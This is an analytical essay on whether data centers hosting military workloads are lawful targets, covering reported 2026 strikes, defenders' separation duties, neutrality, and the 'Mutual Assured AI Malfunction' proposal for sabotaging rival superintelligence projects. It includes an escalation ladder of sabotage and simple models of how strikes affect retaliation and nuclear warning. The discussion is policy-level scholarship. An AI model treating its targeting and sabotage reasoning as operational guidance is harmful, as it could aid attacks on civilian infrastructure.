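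Most states and commentators, including Schmitt, reject the view that a business can be attacked because its revenue funds a war. Revenue passes through markets, budgets and purchasing decisions before it pays for weapons, so its contribution to military action is remote and the military advantage of an attack is uncertain. The view would also make nearly every productive business a target. A refinery that fuels tanks or a data center that runs an army's software still qualifies as a military objective because of that use, regardless of what it earns.

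One tribunal, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, took a broad view of military advantage, writing that few such advantages are more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". Schmitt objects that this reasoning makes the word "military" meaningless. The reasoning would help Iran justify attacking data centers to cause an economic crisis, as it has threatened to do.

The strike on Bank Sepah, which pays most of the salaries of Iran's armed forces, is a borderline case. Paying soldiers supports an army more directly than paying taxes does, but late wages take time to affect the fighting. The broad American view makes such strikes easier to justify, and an enemy could use it to justify strikes on American companies, which own many of the world's most valuable data centers.

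### Legal opinions on the strikes of 2026

None of the lawyers and researchers cited here calls Iran's strikes on Amazon lawful on the known facts. Moffet and Travers consider them likely war crimes. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm institute SIPRI, told Euronews that the site he was discussing was very likely purely civilian and therefore an unlawful target. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the buildings had no present or near-certain military use, but that the public evidence doesn't permit a definitive judgment.

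ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) similarly finds a serious case for attacking a data center that materially sustains intelligence work, planning or AI-enabled targeting, but no public proof that the Gulf sites did so. The economic and symbolic motives that Georgia Tech suggests would not make an attack on a real military objective unlawful, but they can't meet the test's requirement of a military advantage.

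Some strikes on Iranian data centers may be easier to justify. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two in Tehran in early March. SMEX, a digital rights group, cites reports that one of them had links to the Revolutionary Guard. If the Guard used it for operations, it was probably a military objective. Moffet and Travers think there is too little information to decide, though they warn that such strikes risk being indiscriminate.

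If Russia's stated reason for hitting data centers in Kyiv were true, it would satisfy the first part of the test, because processing intelligence for an army is an effective contribution. But Russia offered no evidence in the press accounts. Soldiers' private calls over a household internet provider would not be enough. Ukraine's case against Yandex is at least as weak on the public record, since no one has identified a military workload there. The Sberbank site in Balakovo was still under construction, so Ukraine would have needed reliable evidence of planned military use.

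An earlier Ukrainian attack that Schmitt discusses illustrates a better justification. In July 2026 Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries and killed eight employees. Zelensky said that the warehouses supplied parts for drones and navigation equipment. Schmitt writes that if this was accurate, the warehouses were military objectives, though Ukraine still had to weigh the civilian harm.

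### The defender's duty to separate

Defenders also have obligations under Article 58 of the protocol. As far as feasible, they must keep civilians and civilian objects under their control away from military objectives, and avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Customary international law contains a similar duty. The Tallinn Manual applies this duty to computing, where it means that states should separate, compartmentalize or otherwise shield civilian data and systems.

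Whether shared cloud breaks this duty depends on what is feasible. Moffet and Travers think states must physically separate civilian data centers from military ones, just as they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. South Korea keeps sensitive defense documents and operational plans in a dedicated center, so a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it computing power and storage that state-owned centers could not. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Mayer Brown, warns that separation may not currently be feasible for many technology companies, for example when a ministry buys the same product as everyone else.

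What is feasible depends partly on military needs, so the duty doesn't ban shared cloud outright. Ukraine, which moved its data in an emergency, is easier to excuse than the United States, which has had classified regions since 2014. American practice fits the duty best at Impact Level 6, where Secret work has its own servers, especially if those servers have their own building. At Level 5, the military may only have separate servers in a shared building, which doesn't protect civilian neighbors from a missile.

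If separate buildings are impossible, a state can still choose which civilian work shares a site with its armed forces. Just Security suggests keeping military systems away from health and banking data. Starting when a war begins would be late, because no one can move a data center quickly. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) therefore stresses peacetime decisions about where data centers stand and how states protect them.

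The defender's duty to protect civilians conflicts with good engineering. Spreading a military program over three commercial zones makes it harder to disable but may turn three civilian buildings into military objectives. Putting it in one military building protects civilians but makes the program easier to destroy. Three separate military sites would solve both problems but cost more. Even if the defender fails in its duty, the attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians.

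### When the data is in a third country

Neutral territory is off limits to warring states, but data centers there might hold the warring states' software. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality, a neutral state need not stop warring states from using telegraph and telephone lines that belong to private companies, provided it treats both sides alike. The neutral state may not let them set up their own military communication stations.

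By analogy with the telegraph rules, a neutral state could let an army rent cloud services that are open to everyone, but a cloud region built only for that army would look more like a forbidden communications station. The analogy is uncertain because a telegraph line only carries messages, while a data center can also be used to find targets. If it holds, the law of neutrality favors the use of shared cloud services in neutral states, even though Article 58 favors keeping military and civilian systems in separate buildings.

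A data center can also be a military objective when the attacker has no right to use force against the country it is in. If the main copy of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield map, runs in a NATO state, the building probably passes the two-part test, while a building that holds only the land register would not. Russia would still need a justification under the UN Charter for using force against the host country. UNIDIR warns that armies' use of distant data centers could tempt their enemies to widen a war. An attack can quickly make the host country a party to a conflict. Just Security considers that Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain began an international armed conflict with both states, regardless of what the buildings contained.

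### Reasons to separate and to disclose

Whether the law of war gives governments a reason to separate their military cloud from civilian servers depends on how it is interpreted. In the ICRC's view, civilian servers in the same building add to the harm that an attacker must weigh, so a cynical government could gain some legal protection by mixing the two. The American and Israeli view does not count harm to those servers, so mixing would expose civilians without giving the government that protection.

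A government may also see an advantage in not revealing which data centers do military work. An attacker in doubt must treat a building as civilian, so secrecy may protect the government's military work along with its banks. But this works only if the attacker respects the rule, and an attacker willing to guess may hit a civilian site.

Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicize that their sites are civilian and what harm an attack would cause, since attackers must take that harm into account. The ICRC is developing a digital version of the red cross emblem to mark the systems of hospitals and some humanitarian organizations, but it may not help with shared sites. Governments have reason to be wary of naming individual civilian sites. If a country has 20 large campuses and declares 17 of them free of military work, an enemy will know to look at the other three. A declaration about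 a building can also become false as soon as a military workload moves in.

A military can more safely publish rules about where types of work may be hosted than the addresses of the data centers it uses. Just Security judged that sensitive American work was unlikely to be in the Gulf sites, based on the American rule about where military data may be kept. If no exception to the rule covered the UAE or Bahrain, the Pentagon could have said so without revealing where its data was. That might not have stopped Iran, but it would have made Iran's justification harder to believe.

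## Would striking AI data centers weaken a rival's retaliation?

The data center strikes of 2026 took place during wars that had begun for other reasons, but the best-known proposal for attacking AI data centers concerns rivals still at peace. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that great powers will sabotage any AI project that might let a rival dominate them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

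### The ladder of sabotage

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone had it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to make its rivals' nuclear missiles useless. Because the rivals could not trust a promise never to do so, they would disable the project before it succeeded. A government that expected this would have less reason to start. MAIM aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

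The proposal sets out an escalation ladder for sabotage. It starts with spying, followed by covert interference with training runs and then open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centers come after milder measures have failed, and the last step is a wider conflict in which states threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to explain the ladder to each other beforehand, so that a rival can judge from each step how alarmed the other side is.

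*Superintelligence Strategy* also advises governments to build AI data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. But a remote data center can still serve the military, for example by running targeting software. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that governments that favor MAIM choose remote sites that are also separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure, to lower the risk of escalation.

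Mainstream defense researchers now discuss such attacks too. The Washington think tank CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that American officials rehearse when and how they might try to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The report also raises the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centers, which critics called reckless, according to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026).

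### Critics and replies

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already sabotage frontier AI, because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most labs have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The number of targets depends on the attacker's goal. Stopping one training run might mean disabling a few campuses, while stopping a country's AI progress for years would mean attacking chip factories, power supplies and many smaller sites.

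The number of targets also affects the chance of hitting military work by accident. If each site has a chance s of hosting some, independently of the others, then for n sites

P(at least one hosts military work) = 1 − (1 − s)^n.

If 5 percent of data centers are shared, an illustrative figure, the chance of hitting at least one of them is 14 percent in a raid on three sites, 40 percent for ten and over 99 percent for a hundred. A raid large enough to answer Mazarr's objection would almost certainly hit a shared data center.

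A second objection is that MAIM does not work like nuclear deterrence. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, doubts, among other things, that a state could reliably retaliate or identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because a state disables a project preemptively, when it looks dangerous, rather than in response to an attack. That is a fair defense of the threat, but it does not address how the victim responds. For MAIM to stay limited, a government that has lost its AI project must decide not to start a larger war. That decision will be harder if its air force has lost planning software in the same attack.

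AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will struggle to observe each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, and that MAIM at least proposes remedies, including data center inspections. Military use would make inspections harder to arrange, because few governments would let a rival's inspectors into a data center running their own targeting system. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe address this problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. They argue that civilian and military AI are so closely mixed that checking compliance with an arms control deal would expose both military and economic secrets.

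Mazarr also fears a "hair-trigger" balance, with each side watching the other for a danger with no clear threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees, finding that the risk of escalation rises with or without a deterrence regime. It adds that MAIM works only if the important people already believe in it, and that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". Shared sites create many chances for people to be left uninformed. For example, an air force could move a planning program onto an AI campus without telling the diplomats negotiating over that campus.

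Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss data centers that armed forces share with AI developers, so their replies leave open whether a strike on one would stay limited.

### If retaliatory forces run elsewhere

A raid on AI data centers could remain a denial strike if the forces that would retaliate run on other systems. This argument has to be assembled from work on a different question, whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. In another chapter of the collection, Stanford political scientist James Fearon says he thinks it could not, because a state can hide its launchers, move them, use decoys and isolate their control systems from outside networks. In an emergency, it could also program missiles on isolated equipment before launch and have no contact with them afterward, though Fearon calls that dangerous. Delaney also notes that states can thoroughly isolate nuclear command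 from cyberattack.

Both writers have in mind an attacker with superhuman AI. Losing a rented data center is a much smaller threat, so nuclear forces that could survive such an attacker should also survive that loss, provided their operators really have isolated them. This inference is weaker for conventional forces. Fearon thinks submarines, bombers and mobile launchers can survive a conventional first strike if a state disperses them well, but their crews still need up-to-date target information. The data center strikes in Ukraine and Russia had no reported military effect, though both armies would have tried to hide one.

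A raid that spares the rival's aircraft and missiles also leaves the rival able to use them, so this argument is less reassuring for an attacker than it might seem. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND groups the ways to prevent such raids into protecting the sites, threatening punishment, and reassuring the rival so that it sees less need to attack. The threat of punishment is hard to make believable against a limited or deniable attack, but easier to believe after an open missile strike on home territory, especially if all the victim's forces still work.

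### If the raid looks disarming

Delaney comes closest to the opposite case, writing that an attack on AI infrastructure may look more escalatory than the attacker intended because that infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. The stronger claim, that the victim might take the attack for a disarming strike and respond early or more widely, is an inference from older work on nuclear command.

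That work deals with command, control, communication and intelligence (C3I) systems, which let leaders detect an attack, decide what to do and send orders. Some of these systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An early-warning satellite, for example, watches for nuclear missile launches but may also track conventional missiles. In a conventional war, an enemy might destroy the satellite to protect its conventional missiles and thereby disable part of the victim's nuclear warning system. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this an "incidental attack".

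Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war:

- Crisis instability: the victim fears that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them soon.
- Misinterpreted warning: the victim takes the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike that the enemy isn't planning.
- The damage-limitation window: the victim expects to lose the systems it would need to limit the damage of a nuclear war, and acts while it still has them.

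The risk is growing, Acton (2019) argues in *For Better or for Worse*. Conventional and cyber weapons can now reach more C3I systems, and all three major powers are developing war plans that include attacks on them. American nuclear command relies increasingly on dual-use equipment and has fewer spares because of cost cutting since the Cold War. To deter such attacks, the 2018 U.S. nuclear policy review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to nonnuclear attacks on nuclear C3I. Acton considers this threat disproportionate and easy to dismiss as bluster.

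Some of this account carries over to data centers, although the differences are large. A shared campus can serve several functions, and the attacker may care about only one of them. Cost pushes governments toward sharing in both cases.

| | Early-warning satellite | Shared AI data center |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear role | Known to both sides | Not publicly established |
| Effect of loss on nuclear warning | Immediate gap | None, unless warning software runs there |
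| Time to replace | Months or years | Minutes for a workload with failover, months for the building |
| Can its role change overnight? | Hardly | Yes |

Acton's account fits best where the data center processes warning or intelligence data, since losing a campus that trains a chatbot and runs a fuel-planning program would not blind a state. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that states will have to counter an enemy's algorithms without blinding the enemy and setting off a "dead-hand" spiral, a reference to a Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons automatically. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* expects threats to dual-use command systems to be the main source of miscalculation.

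Data centers are riskier to attack than satellites in one respect, because the attacker may not know that it is doing anything more than stopping a training run. Each side broadly knows which of the other's satellites give nuclear warning and can choose to avoid them.

### If sharing deters the attack

Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council doubt that entanglement is as dangerous as Acton fears. Their paper *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* studies weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. They reject the idea that a state under attack must "use or lose" its nuclear forces, because it always has better choices than starting a nuclear war. They also point out that states have often used such weapons in war, and attacked them, without nuclear escalation. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 is a later example, though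 Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the attack was unlikely to be the start of a nuclear disarming strike.

Kroenig and Massa suggest that there may even be "deterrence through entanglement", in which leaders decide that an attack on a dual-purpose system is too risky. Applied to cloud computing, the argument would be that military work on an AI campus protects the campus by making it riskier to bomb. Kroenig and Massa don't make that argument. They write about weapons, which a state may want to keep ambiguous, rather than commercial buildings that hold other people's data.

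Delaney's estimates show what such deterrence could be worth. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. He puts the chance that China would then use sabotage at 60 percent, and the chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war also at 60 percent. Multiplied together, these give

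0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

for MAIM delaying American AI by six months or more. If military sharing lowered the chance of sabotage from 60 to 40 percent, the total would fall to about 17 percent.

Relying on sharing to deter attacks has two problems. The attacker has to know or suspect that the site is shared, but armed forces usually keep such arrangements secret. Kroenig and Massa also advise that the United States can plan to attack an enemy's dual-capable weapons "without undue fear" of inadvertent nuclear escalation. If other governments take the same view of data centers, sharing will deter very little. Iran attacked Amazon's sites even though it claimed that they served American military intelligence. The risk of attacking a nuclear power's homeland is a more persuasive deterrent, and it applies to major sites in the United States or China whether or not they are shared.

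### Nuclear command and commercial cloud

Which of these arguments applies to nuclear forces depends on where nuclear command systems run. Acton's evidence that the United States increasingly relies on dual-use systems concerns equipment such as communications, and his 2019 essay does not mention commercial cloud. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that AI-enabled systems will become more closely integrated with nuclear command, control and communications, but that integration could happen entirely on government hardware. The Pentagon has not said which command systems run in its classified cloud regions.

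Air defense may be one link. The Air Force's Cloud One platform hosts the application that combines NORAD's radar data. NORAD watches for bombers and cruise missiles, which can carry nuclear weapons. The application is therefore a possible case of entanglement in Acton's sense, because a strike on its servers could weaken warning of both nuclear and conventional attacks.

The NORAD application helps warn of only one kind of attack. Nuclear command also needs to detect ballistic missiles, connect the president with advisers, authenticate a launch order and deliver it to crews. The radars feeding the application would survive the loss of a data center. To judge how much damage a strike could do, an analyst would need to know whether a live copy of the application runs elsewhere and how well NORAD's staff can work from the separate radar feeds without it.

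### A simple model of the loss

For any function that a state needs in order to retaliate, the share lost at a given moment is roughly

L = D × H × U.

D, the function's dependence on cloud, is the share of its output that would be lost if all its cloud services failed and staff did what they could by other means. H is the share of the function's cloud work hosted at the struck sites. U is the share of the work hosted there that engineers have not yet restored.

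The figures below are illustrative. They are based on the assumption that nothing is back after one hour and 40 percent is still missing after three days.

| Function | D | H | Loss after one hour | Loss after three days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear launch | 2% | 25% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Conventional air campaign | 40% | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| Cyber operations | 70% | 50% | 35% | 14% |

The nuclear figure is low because the model assumes that launch crews hardly need the cloud. Restoring service would help them little, since an order may have to get through before engineers can do so. For the figure to be low, D therefore has to be small from the start.

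An air campaign depends on the cloud for targets, fuel and spare parts, but it lasts long enough to recover. If the missing share shrinks at a steady rate that leaves 40 percent after three days, the total loss of service adds up to about 3.3 days. The campaign then loses

0.40 × 0.25 × 3.3 ≈ 0.33 days,

or about eight hours of work. A commander would notice that, but it would not prevent retaliation.

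Cyber operations suffer most in this example because they consist of computing and the example puts half of that computing at the struck sites. On the same assumptions, they lose a little over a day's work. Cyber units can often wait a few days before striking back, so even a 35 percent loss in the first hour might matter little. The loss would matter much more if the strike destroyed the only record of their access to enemy networks.

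In the model, losing a site stops only the work hosted there. But if the whole air campaign's software depends on a single login service at the struck campus, losing that service could stop all of it, including the three quarters hosted elsewhere. H would then in effect be 100 percent, and the first-hour loss would rise from 10 to 40 percent. A raid may also cut power or network links that surviving sites need. However, commanders can give the remaining computing to the most urgent missions, so a 10 percent loss of software output may reduce useful strikes by less than 10 percent.

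### What the victim believes

In the first hours, the victim doesn't know the values of D, H and U either. Its leaders may know only that a large campus is burning and that several military services have stopped. If they guess that nuclear launch depends on the cloud for 10 percent of its work, that all of this work was done at the struck site and that none of it has been restored, they will estimate a 10 percent loss, twenty times the loss in the illustrative example. Mueller argues more generally that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for deterrence than the facts.

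Leaders must also guess what the attacker will do next. Suppose they start with a 20 percent suspicion that the raid is the beginning of a disarming strike. A real disarming strike would interrupt some military service 90 percent of the time. A raid meant only to stop an AI project would do so 5 percent of the time at a separate site, but 90 percent of the time at a shared one. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion after they see which services have failed is

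q′ = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b),

where q is the starting suspicion, and a and b are the chances of seeing that result in a disarming strike and in a raid on AI alone.

| Site | What leaders see | Their suspicion afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | Military services keep running | 3% |
| Shared, and leaders know it | Military services fail | 20% |
| Shared, but leaders think it separate | Military services fail | 82% |

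Separating military systems from AI data centers helps because the victim can quickly see that its forces are unharmed. If leaders know that a site is shared, they learn nothing new from the resulting failures and stay as suspicious as before. The danger arises when a government doesn't know where its own software runs. This can realistically happen, because an agency may depend on a contractor that uses a cloud region the agency was never told about.

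How leaders act on their suspicion depends on the cost of being wrong. Let V be the harm they would avoid by striking the attacker's forces at once if the raid really is disarming, and C the harm they would cause by doing so if it isn't. Striking at once makes sense only if

qV > (1 − q)C, or q > C / (C + V),

where q is now their suspicion after seeing which services failed. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, and only the leaders in the last row of the table cross it. If a mistaken nuclear launch would be 99 times worse than waiting, the threshold is 99 percent and none of them cross it. This supports Kroenig and Massa's doubts about nuclear escalation, but leaves a real danger of early conventional strikes on missile bases, ships and command posts. The true military loss, L, does not appear in the calculation at all.

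The result also depends on the leaders' starting suspicion. If it were 1 percent, as might be reasonable in calm times, even the misinformed leaders would end up at only about 15 percent. A raid would be far more dangerous during a war or a crisis over Taiwan, which may also be when one is most likely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that sabotage has typically happened in wartime, and calls the destruction of data centers a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China. Mueller adds that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI sector to weaken its military or economic power, whatever it thought about superintelligence.

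An attacker's announcement that it was hitting only an AI project would prove little, because a state launching a disarming strike would have every reason to say the same. The weapon may also alarm the victim before it lands. Delaney notes that China seems to lack long-range missiles that the United States would know were non-nuclear, so American leaders might mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one.

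### Remedies and what they cost

Separate military sites would cost little compared with what the AI industry spends. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) projects that America's largest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of government capacity. At that price, a 100-megawatt military site would cost just under $4 billion, or about 0.6 percent of the $670 billion. But that is also about as much as the Pentagon had ordered through its main cloud contract in almost three years, and the military would need at least a second site to survive losing one.

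Separation may also make a rival more willing to launch a raid, because the raid is less likely to start a general war. If separation halved the expected harm of a raid but made one three times as likely, the overall danger would rise by half. Delaney's advice reflects this trade-off. He suggests separate, remote sites for a government that wants MAIM to work, but protected and dispersed ones for a government that would rather race. Separation is also easy to reverse in countries such as China and Russia, where the state can take over commercial capacity in an emergency.

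Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognizably different, for example by giving it distinct hardware. A group of leading states and companies would set the standards and exclude those that broke them. The distinction would help an attacker avoid military systems and help the victim believe that the attacker had tried to. But the armed forces want the same chips and models as commercial customers, and would lose some of the convenience of sharing them. The distinction would also make military AI easier to find for an enemy that wanted to hit it.

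An easier step would be for a government to declare that no nuclear command system runs in any commercial data center, which would reveal no addresses. The declaration would have to be true, and rivals would need some reason to believe it. It might also reassure an attacker that it could bomb such a site without affecting nuclear forces. Mazarr favors a different declaration, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. But CNAS notes that their leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks.

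Acton's simplest suggestion is to make a state's own defense officials more aware of entanglement. For cloud computing, that would mean keeping an up-to-date list of which command and warning systems run where, which leaders could consult within minutes of an attack. In the example above, such a list would keep the misinformed leaders' suspicion at 20 percent instead of rising to 82. The main difficulty is keeping the list current, because software can change regions in an afternoon and a monthly report could quickly be out of date. The list would also be a valuable target for foreign spies.

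Spare capacity reduces U. If a second site can take on half of the work still missing after three days, the air campaign's loss at that point falls from 4 to 2 percent. For nuclear warning, a backup that takes three days to start is useless, so the second copy would have to run all the time, which would require roughly twice as many servers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States discourage attacks by making its whole AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr similarly recommends dispersing and hardening it, and preserving the ability to retaliate by many means.

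Hendrycks and Khoja object to some forms of hardening because a rival may see a heavily protected AI project as preparation for a bid for dominance. A government could meet part of this objection by protecting only its military workloads. Fuel-planning programs and radar displays run on ordinary servers, and backup copies of them would not speed up AI training. Backups for military AI models are harder to distinguish from commercial AI capacity because they need the same kind of chips. A rival that saw a new hall of idle GPUs could not easily tell whether they were meant to keep a targeting system running or to train the next model.
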